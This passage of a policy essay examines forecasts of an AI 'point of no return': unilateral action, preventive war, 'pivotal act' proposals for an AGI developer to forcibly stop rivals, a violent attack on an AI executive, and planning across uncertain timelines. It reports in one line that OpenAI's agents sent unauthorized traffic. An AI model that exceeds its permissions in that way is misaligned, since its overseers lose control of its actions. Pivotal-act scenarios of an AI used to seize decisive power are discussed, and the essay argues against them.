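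### The unilateralist's curse

The laboratory could also be wrong about the 3 percent. Whoever goes ahead with a drastic act is especially likely to have overestimated its value. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why with a comparison to auctions. When many bidders guess what an object is worth, the winner has probably guessed too high. Similarly, when many well-meaning people could each take a harmful step, the one who takes it will have judged it too favorably, even if nobody is selfish or biased toward action.

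If each of N actors has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 15 actors and a 5 percent chance of error each, that chance is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54 percent.

| Number of actors | Each has a 5% chance of error | Each has a 10% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% |
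| 15 | 54% | 79% |
| 50 | 92% | 99% |

If deadline pressure made each of the 15 actors slightly more likely to misjudge the act, the danger from the whole group would grow a great deal. Their errors may not be independent, though. If all 15 relied on the same forecast and made exactly the same mistake, either everyone would act or nobody would, so the chance of a mistaken act would be 5 percent. But a persuasive forecast that was wrong could also raise everyone's chance of error at once.

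The usual corrections are to wait and to ask other people. If each of the 15 actors had to judge the act a second time, independently of the first, the chance that anyone acted would fall from 54 percent to about 4 percent. If they decided by majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision would be less than one in five million. Second judgments are seldom independent of the first, so these figures overstate how well both methods work, but even a much weaker correction would help.

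A deadline makes it harder to consult others and to delay acting. Bostrom and colleagues note that communication is often "costly and time-consuming", and that people in this situation may not know who the others are. Their example of successful delay is the moratorium that American microbiologists agreed on in mid-1974 for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. It held until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines. The biologists could wait that long partly because they had stopped the research they were worried about. An AI project may continue while a group waits to act against it.

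Some corrections are quick enough for someone with a week left to make. A person can obey existing laws, or imagine a vote among everyone able to take the same step and act only if most would approve. A person can also demand a wider margin for error. In one of the paper's examples, the true value of an act varies about as much as people's errors in judging it. Each of two actors should then go ahead only if the act looks at least 0.54 standard deviations better than doing nothing, and each of four actors only if it looks a full standard deviation better. The paper's slogan for deferring to the group is "comply in action, defy in thought," and none of these corrections requires people to change their minds about the danger.

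The paper also gives an example of someone abandoning restraint because of a deadline. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realized that splitting uranium could produce a chain reaction and an enormously powerful bomb, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on such a bomb. He couldn't check this, but it persuaded him to confide in colleagues, which, in the paper's account, set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat and left the Manhattan Project. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he did more harm than good by speaking up.

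History also offers an argument for acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* builds on an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that, judged by the historical record, their advice to conform might not have done more good than harm. They suggest that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than failed ones, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that more of it was beneficial.

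This is a serious objection to conformity in general, but Ellsberg is a poor precedent for drastic action against AI. He gave the public information and let them decide what to do about the war. An employee who reveals that a company is hiding a dangerous system does something similar, but someone who uses force to stop the company makes the decision for everyone.

The unilateralist's curse applies to refusals too. If a treaty needs all 15 countries to join, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a good treaty to be bad, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one stays out. People who organize around a treaty deadline should therefore expect holdouts, and a frustrated supporter might be tempted to act without them.

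### Better now than later

Even actors who make no mistakes can have a reason to strike before a deadline. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why rational states fight when some peaceful deal would leave both sides better off than war would. One answer concerns preventive war, in which a weakening state attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

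Suppose two countries divide something worth one unit a year, and value each later year 10 percent less than the one before, so that the whole future is worth 10 units. One country is weakening, and has a 60 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 20 percent chance from next year on. The winner takes everything, and each side loses one unit by fighting.

Fighting now is worth 5 units to the weakening country, which is 60 percent of 10, minus 1 unit for losses from fighting. From next year, fighting would be worth only 1 unit, so its rival would need to offer only that much to keep the peace. Even if the rival gives up everything this year, peace is worth at most 1.9 units, which is 1 from this year plus 0.9 from next year's offer after discounting. The weakening country attacks now because 1.9 is less than the 5 it expects from fighting.

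Both countries would do better with a permanent deal that gave the declining country 6 units and its rival 4. But the rival can't commit to still giving that much once it is stronger, and no higher authority can force it to. Fearon argues that the declining country attacks because it fears the peace it will later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked.

A slower decline can remove the country's reason to attack. If its chance of winning fell only from 60 to 55 percent, peace could be worth 5.05 units, slightly more than war. It is therefore more dangerous for a rival state to believe that its influence will disappear on a single day than to believe that it will fade over many years. Kokotajlo's critic objected to talk of "the day" because it was inaccurate, and this danger is a practical reason to avoid it as well.

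Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders were willing to risk a wider war partly because they feared the growth of Russian military power. He doesn't think this fear alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would give way. Fearon thinks the fear made them more willing to gamble, and that it combined with other causes, such as each side's uncertainty about what the others would do.

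*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the theory to superintelligence. It estimates a more than 50 percent chance that a country that develops superintelligence alone would gain a decisive strategic advantage. The country could then break any earlier promise without fear of punishment. Its rivals might accept the superintelligence if they were sure to share its benefits, but they have no way to be sure, so they may prefer to fight before it exists. The essay calls this pre-emptive war, but in Fearon's terms it is preventive, because the motive is to avoid a future loss of power rather than to gain the advantage of striking first.

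Companies can't usually go to war, but a similar motive can make them race. Suppose two companies would each rather spend another six months testing their models, provided the other did the same. One of them expects its rival's lead to become permanent by the end of the year. The rival could offer to share its later profits, or its influence over how AI develops, but the offer is worth little without someone to enforce it. The company that expects to fall behind may therefore cut its testing short, even if its forecast is accurate and its executives regret the risk.

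Better judgment reduces the unilateralist's curse but doesn't remove this motive, because in Fearon's model both sides already agree about their strength. Changing the situation can help. For example, a rising power can give away some of its new strength to avoid being attacked, as European powers sometimes did by letting their rivals gain territory in compensation. For AI, the essay recommends more openness about what the leading systems can do, though it warns that what a country learns might alarm it more. It also suggests ways to make promises believable, such as reliable lie detection for leaders, or AI systems that would refuse to help their own country disempower others. Neither yet exists in a form that rival governments could rely on.

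### Pivotal acts

The best-known proposal for acting alone on AI risk is the "pivotal act", a single decisive step that would prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. In most versions, the first developer to build a safe AGI would use it to force every other project to stop.

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch criticized the idea that the first developer of AGI should forcibly stop the others. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously held this view. They argued that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the first developer let others continue, one of them would eventually build an unsafe system. Critch agreed with the first claim, and would have agreed with the second if it had said "the world" instead of the first developer. But he denied that these claims gave the developer a reason to attack the others.

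His main reason was that the developer has other options. Before it has AGI, it will probably have built other surprising things, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders could then help bring in regulation. The argument for a pivotal act assumes that the developer must do everything itself.

Critch also thought that planning such an act would do harm years before anyone carried it out. Other institutions would stop cooperating with the developer, and its own staff would distrust colleagues who seemed less committed. As employees moved between companies, competitors would learn of the plan, fear for their property and even their safety, and race harder. If the team acquired a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before its competitors could stop it or defend themselves. The faster race and the pressure to act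 would worsen the shortage of time that had motivated the plan.

He thought humanity should be able to shut down an out-of-control AI in an emergency, with as little other damage as possible, but that AGI developers should not be the ones planning the shutdown.

A commenter answered that people who favor pivotal acts expect attempts to persuade institutions to fail, and aren't making a logical mistake. The commenter argued that saying the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if nobody can convince the United Nations to care: "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan." The commenter did agree with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action is harmful. Another commenter thought many supporters would concede that a pivotal act was unlikely to work, but would consider regulation even less likely.

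So the disagreement is largely about whether institutions can be persuaded in time, which a forecast point of no return is also meant to estimate. But even if the pessimists are right and regulation has, say, a 2 percent chance of success, it doesn't follow that a pivotal act has a 3 percent chance, or that trying one would leave the 2 percent intact. Another reader suggested that even then, the developer of a safe AGI might have better uses for it, such as defending people against attacks, deterring reckless projects, or helping rivals reach agreements. The reader acknowledged that a more cautious project might be overtaken, but Critch's opponents would still need to explain why force is better than all of these.

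In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch accepted that the world might need to change course but proposed that many people and institutions bring this about through many acts. He expected this to take more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. Others objected to the concept of a pivotal act itself. One critic compared AI to a nuclear power plant, which is safe mostly because of many layers of protection, even though a heroic team of firefighters might occasionally prevent a disaster. A defender of pivotal acts replied that a general rule about complex systems can't show whether AI is an exception to it. That reply is fair, but it leaves open whether AI is an exception.

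The comments under Alfour's essay on hard and soft points of no return show how quickly a closing window can lead people to extreme options. One reader thought a single country could still lead the way to a ban on superintelligence, and Alfour asked how. The reader listed nuclear threats by a national leader, a secret state project to carry out a pivotal act, and two kinds of coup. The reader offered these scenarios to show that the window was still open, not to recommend them, and added that none was pleasant or sure to succeed.

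The reader's list also included an election victory for opponents of AI. The reader thought the main objection to this option was that four years is far too long to wait when AI is advancing so fast. The democratic route would have looked much better with a later deadline.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In April 2026 police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, after an attack on the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) charges him with possessing an unregistered firearm and attempting to destroy property, and the local district attorney has charged him with attempted murder. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that at a hearing on July 8 the judge scheduled his preliminary hearing, and more information came out about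 his mental health. These are accusations, and that report gives no verdict.

Authorities say he intended to kill Altman. Fortune (2026) reported that the federal complaint describes him as an opponent of AI who had written about "our impending extinction". The nearest thing to a deadline is a message he had posted months earlier in PauseAI's public chat: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." According to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026), a moderator responded with a warning that PauseAI bans people who advocate violence.

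The message expresses a sense that time is running out, but none of the quotations in these reports mentions a year or a forecast, so they don't document a link to any particular deadline. He might have thought the same way even if nobody had published a date. Two days after the attack, someone in a car appeared to fire a shot at Altman's property. The police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a firearm, and Thubron's *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* gives no motive connected with AI.

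One case isn't enough to tell how often fear of a deadline leads to violence, but it does show that people who speak publicly about a shortage of time can't choose who hears them.

### Whether the defenders' replies are enough

PauseAI condemned the attack and called violence against anyone "antithetical to everything we stand for". It said Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages over about two years and had no other involvement with the group. It also warned that without peaceful ways to express legitimate concerns, more people might act alone.

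PauseAI's condemnation seems sincere, and it rejects the feared argument's premise that an individual is entitled to use violence. But it gives no reason that would persuade someone who already thinks the emergency overrides ordinary morality. The moderator's earlier warning was more practical, though it did not prevent the attack.

In the comments on his 2020 post, Kokotajlo warned that a political movement could easily backfire. He thought lobbying and work in think tanks were better while there was still no massive organized opposition, and he feared that once the subject became partisan, two extreme camps would fight over it and careful solutions would lose. If even a peaceful movement can ruin a good opportunity, violence is much more likely to. Because this argument concerns consequences, even someone who cares only about preventing an AI catastrophe has reason to accept it, whatever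 they think about the rights of AI executives.

Other defenders use the same urgency to argue for joint action. Colbourn wants a treaty, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors want a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Both proposals assume that ordinary means can work in time. They also address the preventive motive better than condemnation can, because a verified agreement would give each side less reason to fear what the other will do once ahead.

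But this reply weakens as the date approaches. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and the forecast leaves five, a campaigner can say there is time. When the forecast leaves two, the campaigner has to revise the date, find a faster plan, or admit that the treaty will be too late. At that point, a defender who opposed drastic action only because a treaty would work better no longer has a reason to oppose it.

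Some replies to this objection hold however close the forecast date is. Anyone who uses a forecast can make them, but defenders seldom state them alongside the date. The point of no return may come later than forecast, and a drastic action that fails could waste the remaining time. The person most eager to act has probably overestimated how much good the action would do, and having little time doesn't make that person's judgment more reliable or give them authority over everyone else. Together these replies rebut the case for an individual or company acting alone out of concern for the common good. They are less effective against a state that expects to lose its power to a rival, because it could accept all of them and still prefer to fight now.

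## The objection that one date merges different actors' deadlines

A state that fears falling behind a rival has powers that a student choosing a doctorate lacks, and its influence will probably run out at a different time. A forecast of a single point of no return gives both the same date. That can mislead people because one group may lose its influence while others keep theirs, and because some actors can do something useful within a month while others need years.

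### A group's influence and humanity's

Kokotajlo defined the point of no return as the time when "we AI risk reducers" lose their influence, yet the title of his post presents it as the date of AI takeover. The title fits this definition only if nobody else can prevent a takeover after that.

This is close to true in his story about a contained superhuman agent. It isn't true in the persuasion story, where people no longer listen to the group, but governments still have all their powers and could use them for their own reasons, for example after an accident. In the variant where the group falls apart, nothing outside it needs to have changed.

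Suppose a joint halt by the two leading governments would raise the chance of a good outcome by 30 percentage points, and the governments have a 20 percent chance of agreeing to it without outside pressure. If campaigners can raise that chance to 30 percent, their influence adds 3 points to the chance of a good outcome. Once politics has turned against the campaigners, their influence adds nothing and their point of no return has passed, but the governments can still gain the full 30 points by agreeing to stop.

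Every plan open to the group is also open to humanity, so if both use the same standard of success, humanity's point of no return can't come before the group's. A member of the group can sensibly use the group's date to choose a career, but that date doesn't justify telling a government that it is too late to act.

A defender could answer that the two dates nearly coincide if nobody outside the group understands the danger, but this was more plausible in 2020 than it is now. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Dario Amodei called for slower progress at the frontier in September 2026 and Sam Altman agreed. The same month, a United Nations scientific panel warned that preventing a critical incident today gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. Governments can now hear about the danger from many people outside the group.

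A group's influence can also depend on who holds office. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. If the AI Futures Project's best chance of changing policy is through readers like him, an election could end that chance without reducing the American government's power.

### Counting back from the date a measure is needed

An actor's deadline is the date by which its measure must take effect, minus the measure's lead time. Suppose a measure must be in force by the end of 2029. A company that needs a month to stop a training run can wait until the end of November 2029. Legislators who need two years to pass a law must start by the end of 2027. Governments that need four years to agree on a treaty should have started by the end of 2025. In October 2026, the company has more than three years left, the legislators have about 15 months, and the governments are already more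 than nine months late.

Starting late can still be useful. If a treaty takes four years to put in place and work begins in October 2026, it would take effect in October 2030. If the end of 2029 is only a median forecast of when the world will need the treaty, it still has some chance of being in time, though less than 50%.

People who want someone else to act must also allow time for persuasion. If campaigners need two years to win over enough legislators to start the two-year law, the legislators still have until the end of 2027, but the campaigners only had until the end of 2025.

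The end of 2029 may not suit every measure, either. A company that refuses to release a model has to hold to that refusal on the planned release date, but governments may need to start tracking chips years earlier. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a plan in which governments prohibit training runs above a set amount of computing power and gather AI chips into data centers that inspectors can monitor. If too many chips have already disappeared or reached countries that refuse inspection, someone could secretly use them for a large training run.

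### How long real measures take

The hypothetical two years for a law is realistic for an American state but much too short for the European Union. Times in the table are measured from a bill's introduction or the European Commission's proposal. The EU's "high-risk" duties cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and in products that already have safety rules.

| Measure | Start | Takes effect | Lead time | Latest start for effect by the end of 2029 |
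|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, on safety at the largest AI developers | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Early 2028 |
| A book, by Toby Ord's estimate | – | – | 5 years | End of 2024 |
| EU AI Act, first high-risk duties | April 2021 | December 2027 | 6 years 7 months | May 2023 |
| EU AI Act, later high-risk duties | April 2021 | August 2028 | 7 years 3 months | September 2022 |

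European legislators lengthened their own lead time after the AI Act became law by postponing duties that would have begun in August 2026. A law can also take effect before the provision that matters to a plan. Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, so anyone relying on those audits has to use that date. None of these laws would halt AI development, and a law that did would probably meet more opposition and take longer.

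Fear might make governments act faster. Barnett thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept intrusive inspections today but might accept them to avoid a race to catastrophe. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to invasive monitoring of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust. But fear can speed up an agreement more easily than the engineering needed to verify it. Monitoring equipment for AI chips would have to withstand a state's attempts to defeat it, and so far developers have built little more than prototypes.

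A company may also need longer than a month, because it has to notice the problem before it can decide what to do. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. With a two-month delay, the company in the example would need the first warning by the end of September 2029 instead of the end of November.

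### Deadlines that depend on one another

A company can slow only its own work. If the leading company stops training a dangerous model and its nearest rival, four months behind, carries on, the pause delays the arrival of such a model by four months. Barnett makes a similar point about states, which risk falling behind if they slow down alone.

The company's late deadline therefore assumes that something will restrain its rivals by the end of 2029. If the rivals are all in one country, a law that takes two years to pass might restrain them, and legislators must start on it by the end of 2027. If some are abroad, a treaty that takes four years may be necessary, and governments should have started on it in 2025. When measures work only in combination, the plan must start by the earliest of their deadlines. A chief executive who expects to have until November 2029 may find by then that the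 company can still stop, but that stopping would achieve almost nothing because its rivals are unrestrained.

One actor can also bring forward another's deadline. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, according to Barnett, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the model's weights, and the weights of the best open models take up only about a terabyte, so a government cannot reliably prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Once a company has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments have to monitor small clusters as well as large ones. A company could therefore eliminate governments' easiest option, monitoring only large clusters, before any of them noticed.

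Early work can move a deadline later. If starting to track chips and share information now cut the treaty's lead time from four years to two, its latest start would move from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027, and it would no longer be late. The slowdown that Kokotajlo and his co-authors want would delay the point of no return itself and give everyone more time, but it first requires a deal between governments, which is one of the slowest measures.

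An AI company can take some steps without waiting for its rivals. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company publish who can stop its work, how long it took to build each model and how long an independent team took to check it. One company could do this alone next week. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop certain actions would come later, and a law later still. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older safeguards, from referees to bank supervision, and found that almost all of them began when one party adopted a single rule without waiting for others.

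This is a useful reply to anyone who thinks no one can start until everyone does. But a list of safeguards that spread can't show how often one actor adopted a rule and no others followed. The first step is also easy partly because it doesn't require the company to slow down, and measures that would restrain a company still depend on its rivals.

### Whether a single country can still lead

Alfour doubts that a single G20 country could still set out to ban superintelligence. More broadly, he wrote in *AI Timelines and Points of no return* that any Western country could once have decided to fight off the big technology companies and lead others in doing so, which he now finds inconceivable.

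The commenter who disagreed found China the easiest case to imagine, because Xi Jinping could order a secret study of how to stop superintelligence and count on the country to follow him. In a democracy, mass unemployment caused by AI might lead even sitting politicians to change their positions. But the commenter warned that a small actor might build superintelligence despite a ban.

Alfour and Barnett disagree partly because they have different countries in mind. China and the United States are the main developers of AI as well as the dominant powers, and Barnett thinks an agreement could form around them, with each bringing in its allies. A policy change in either country would alter the race directly. Most of the G20 could not do this and would have to persuade one of those two governments or build a coalition. Alfour's view could therefore hold for most countries but not for China and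 the United States, which matter most.

Different actors may also mean different things by losing the chance. A government that could still act effectively but doesn't want to hasn't passed its own point of no return, because it could change its mind. For campaigners in that country, the government's reluctance is an obstacle they may be unable to overcome in time. Alfour's remark is more convincing when applied to the campaigners. The commenter's scenarios show that governments still have options, but not that they are likely to use them.

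### Years quoted without a "we"

Kokotajlo's reply that the date was always relative to a "we" answers the objection to his definition, since anyone who applies the definition carefully will get one date for campaigners and another for legislators. But the reply doesn't justify quoting a single year in public, because most people who hear the year never hear which group it applies to. Kokotajlo's post concludes that what matters is when it becomes "too late for us to change the direction things are going". Readers of the whole post can tell who "us" is, but a minister who hears only that sentence may reasonably think "us" means everyone.

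DitchAI's countdown to October 9, 2027, applies one date to actors who need different amounts of time. A company that needs a month could still act in early September 2027. At the RAISE Act's pace, legislators would have had to introduce a bill by December 2025, and governments would have had to begin work on a treaty that takes four years in October 2023. The campaign's supporters can reduce the danger only if companies or governments respond to them. In October 2026 the countdown shows a year left, but supporters have less than that to persuade a company, and at these speeds it is already too late to obtain a law or a treaty.

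No single date is a cautious choice for both slow and quick actors. Publishing the earliest date suits the slow ones, but it could make the quick ones give up. If a campaign announces that the point of no return, meaning the last chance to start a treaty, passed in 2025, a company may conclude that its own decision in 2029 won't matter. If the campaign announces November 2029 instead, the treaty's supporters will think they have three more years.

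### A forecast for each actor

A forecast that kept these deadlines separate would name each actor, its measure and the other actors it depends on. In this invented example, the treaty and the law still have to be in force by the end of 2029, and the company has allowed two months for confusion before the month it needs to decide.

| Who acts | Measure | Lead time | Latest start | What else has to happen |
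|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading governments | A treaty limiting training | 4 years | End of 2025 | Rivals accept inspection |
| Campaigners | Pressure for a licensing law | 4 years, including 2 of persuasion | End of 2025 | Legislators respond |
| Legislators | A licensing law | 2 years | End of 2027 | Regulators can detect large training runs |
| An AI company | Stopping a training run | 3 months | End of September 2029 | A law or treaty restrains rivals |

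A real forecast would give a range for every date and lead time. It would also have to include each measure's chance of success if started on time, since a deadline matters little if the measure would probably fail anyway.

Two works from 2026 supply parts of such a forecast, though neither gives dates. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe what AI companies, developers of open models, governments and investors could each do alone. Barnett examines governments in more depth and lists 15 ways they could lose the ability to restrain AI. He classes four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse, and shows which ones could cause or worsen others. He declines to name points of no return because nobody knows, for example, how many untracked chips would be too many.

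One of his examples shows roughly how wide the ranges would be. Estimates of how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability run from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today, and inspectors can't find clusters of 10 chips or fewer. Governments would lose control of training once the requirement fell a thousandfold. That would take about 6.3 years at the slower rate and 1.7 years at the faster one, so a forecaster starting in October 2026 could put the governments' date anywhere from mid-2028 to early 2033.

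## The case for planning without a single date

If a forecaster can say only that governments' deadline falls between mid-2028 and early 2033, planning around one year in that range ignores most of the forecast. People could instead plan for the whole range, or decide in advance how to respond to a particular sign of danger whenever it appears. The objections to a single date matter only if one of these alternatives works better, and some of the alternatives also need a deadline.

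### Planning for a spread of dates

Toby Ord makes the fullest case for planning across the whole range of possible dates in his 2026 essay on timelines. He thinks people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones, because well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. Anyone with a narrow forecast has to assume that equally capable people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, even though those people will see more clearly about half the time.

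Individual forecasters are also less sure than their reputations suggest. Ege Erdil, who co-founded Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work, while Kokotajlo usually gives much earlier dates. Yet in 2023 they and Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs, and their ranges overlapped a good deal. The AI Futures Project's forecasts for superintelligence are wider still. Kokotajlo gives a 10 percent chance that it comes by 2027 and a 10 percent chance that it comes after 2195. Lifland's years are 2028 and 2165.

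Ord's own forecast for transformative AI is also broad, with a median of 2038. Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Ord reports that Ord can't rule out transformative AI arriving within nine months, though he thinks that is less likely.

Ord split one of Kokotajlo's forecasts by American presidential term to show what a single year leaves out. The forecast is for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

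| Presidential term | Kokotajlo's chance that such AI arrives |
|---|---|
| Current, until January 2029 | 28% |
| Next, until January 2033 | 35% |
| The one after, until January 2037 | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Someone who prepared only for the most likely term would have a 65 percent chance of preparing for the wrong one. Or suppose governments start work in October 2026 on a treaty that takes four years, so that it takes effect in October 2030, partway through the next term. If the arrival of such AI is the deadline, the treaty has at least a 28 percent chance of being too late and at least a 37 percent chance of being in time. Whether governments should start depends on how much good the treaty would do if it were in time, which they can't learn from a single forecast year.

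Ord warns governments against two ways of misusing uncertainty. A minister who hears that experts disagree may adopt whichever date is most convenient. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as usual because the experts also think it might not. Other officials may wait for the uncertainty to clear, but Ord expects that to happen only when transformative AI is almost here, leaving time only for crude, hurried responses.

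Ord therefore wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for an early arrival. He suspects that people who already specialize in AI risk make the opposite mistake and neglect slow projects. A commenter disagreed, complaining that research on problems other than alignment almost never considers how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. The commenter also thought specialists did too much work on alignment and too little on delaying AI. Ord admitted he didn't know how all the specialists' work was divided, and the commenter gave no figures.

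A late arrival would also change which plans work. By 2035 other companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and widespread unemployment might have turned voters against AI. A plan that relies on knowing today's executives and officials would lose much of its value, and regulation that seems impossible now might be popular. Ord would spend less time on daily AI news and be less willing to compromise his values to please whoever is currently in charge.

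A slow project pays off only if transformative AI arrives late enough, but it can be worth starting without certainty that it will. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have its effect and gives transformative AI a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have had. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he thought there was no time to write another, but he now believes he gave that argument too much weight. He guesses that a person's best option, if it takes 5 to 10 years to pay off, will remain the best about half the time after they allow for AI's arrival, because it is often several times better than the second best.

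Ord's examples show how valuable slow work can be when there is time for it. In 2009 he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ten years ago Allan Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. But Ord chose projects that succeeded, and each had about a decade or more to grow, so they provide little evidence about how often a field founded in 2026 would have that much time.

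Ord's method still depends on deadlines. In Wiblin's summary, transformative AI represents "the deadline for alignment", and working out that a book keeps 80 percent of its value requires a forecast of when the book would come too late. Ord replaces one year with a probability for every year, and Kokotajlo's forecasts already have that form. Ord's essay is therefore a strong argument against organizing around a single year, but it doesn't argue against forecasting the point of no return.

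### When effort counts for more

A planner who has the whole distribution also has to estimate what effort would achieve under each possible date. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that influence ends within one year, a 50 percent chance that it ends between one and six years from now, and a 40 percent chance that it lasts longer. A quick project takes one year and a slow one takes six. The other numbers in the table are the value of each project in each case.

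| | Influence ends within one year (10%) | Ends in one to six years (50%) | Ends later (40%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Slow project | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Quick project, if effort counts double in the middle case | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.4 |

The median date falls between one and six years from now. A planner who treated it as the deadline would drop the slow project and give up a quarter of the expected value. But the quick project becomes the better choice if it is worth more than 1.6 in the middle case, so a fairly small disagreement about how much effort achieves can reverse the decision even when everyone accepts the same forecast.

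Ryan Greenblatt, a member of the technical staff at Redwood Research, replied that he agreed with many of Ord's points but thought most people should still focus on short timelines. He argues that if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each additional person matters more. Less will have changed by then, which makes it easier to target the right companies and techniques. He also thinks an early arrival is more dangerous, which leaves more risk to reduce, and that people reason more practically about events that are close.

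Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and a 50 percent chance within five. Taking other experts' views into account made his median somewhat later but also raised his probability for very early dates, so his conclusion barely changed.

He also argued that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. This difference could determine which of the two projects is better even if effort never counts double. Suppose the people who finish the quick project can apply what they learned to further work if influence lasts more than six years. The quick project is then better if that further work is worth more than 0.75.

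Planners can use the same reasoning to replace a deadline with a weight for each period. In conversation with a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greenblatt endorsed rough figures for when people will make the most important decisions about AI. The writer then assumed that a given amount of work achieves three times as much before 2029 as from 2029 to 2036, and a third as much after 2036.

| Period | Share of important decisions | How far work goes | Share after weighting |
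|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Someone might be choosing between a policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree that would make her 40 percent more effective from 2029 until the end of 2036. If each option is scored by the share of important decisions made while she is working, adjusted for her effectiveness, the job scores 60 and the degree 63. If work before 2029 counts three times as much, the job's score rises to 90 and the degree's stays at 63. The job scores higher if early work counts more than 1.2 times as much as later work.

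The writer adapted the weights from a survey about a somewhat different question and thought they might be completely wrong. Still, this method answers the objection that influence declines gradually, because it doesn't assume that influence ends on a particular day. It also allows for important decisions after AI arrives. Greenblatt's median for fully automated AI research is early 2031, but 60 percent of the important decisions in his figures come after 2032, so someone who stopped work when AI reached that milestone would miss most of them.

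Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines whether early dates deserve the extra weight. It compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. To find how much good a person does by preventing an AI takeover, it multiplies the reduction in risk by how good the future would be without one, so two efforts that reduce the risk equally can differ in value.

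In Forethought's rough estimates, a future without takeover is worth 30 to 50 percent more if automation comes by 2035 than if it comes by 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes it more likely that a few people will seize extreme power. The 2035 future is also worth 55 to 90 percent more than the 2045 one, largely because authoritarian governments such as China's would probably have more influence by then. These figures depend on difficult political judgments, and Forethought presents the whole note as tentative.

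Suppose a researcher could lower the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points if AI comes by 2027, or by 1 point if it comes by 2035, and that the later future is worth 40 percent more. Her work is then worth 1.5 under the early date and 1.4 under the later one. But if she thinks the later date is twice as likely, she should prepare for it. The greater value of work under one date is a reason to favor that date only when it outweighs any difference in probability.

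Forethought's answer also depends on who is planning. Experienced researchers who can start now probably do best to focus on the early dates. Funders may do better to prepare for 2035, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year or two, and if AI arrives later there is time to train people and build organizations. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and labor for this work, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. At that rate, its resources would be two to six times as large after eight more years. People who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, probably have the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years.

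Greenblatt's advice may be right for many readers without being right for a whole movement. If everyone planned around one date, it would probably be the wrong date for funders, researchers, or both.

### A pause whatever the date

Some campaigners think forecasts don't need so much attention. A forum post titled *enough about ai timelines we already know what we need to* argues that most changes in forecasts don't matter to people who have a strong intervention, such as a pause in AI development. It suggests that a plan that depends on every small update is "probably too finicky to be working on in the first place."

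The argument for planning without a single date is sound when one plan is best under every plausible date. Someone who thinks a pause would help whether dangerous AI is two years away or twenty can support one without deciding which is right. A year without major events also does less damage to a campaign for a pause if the campaign hasn't predicted a date.

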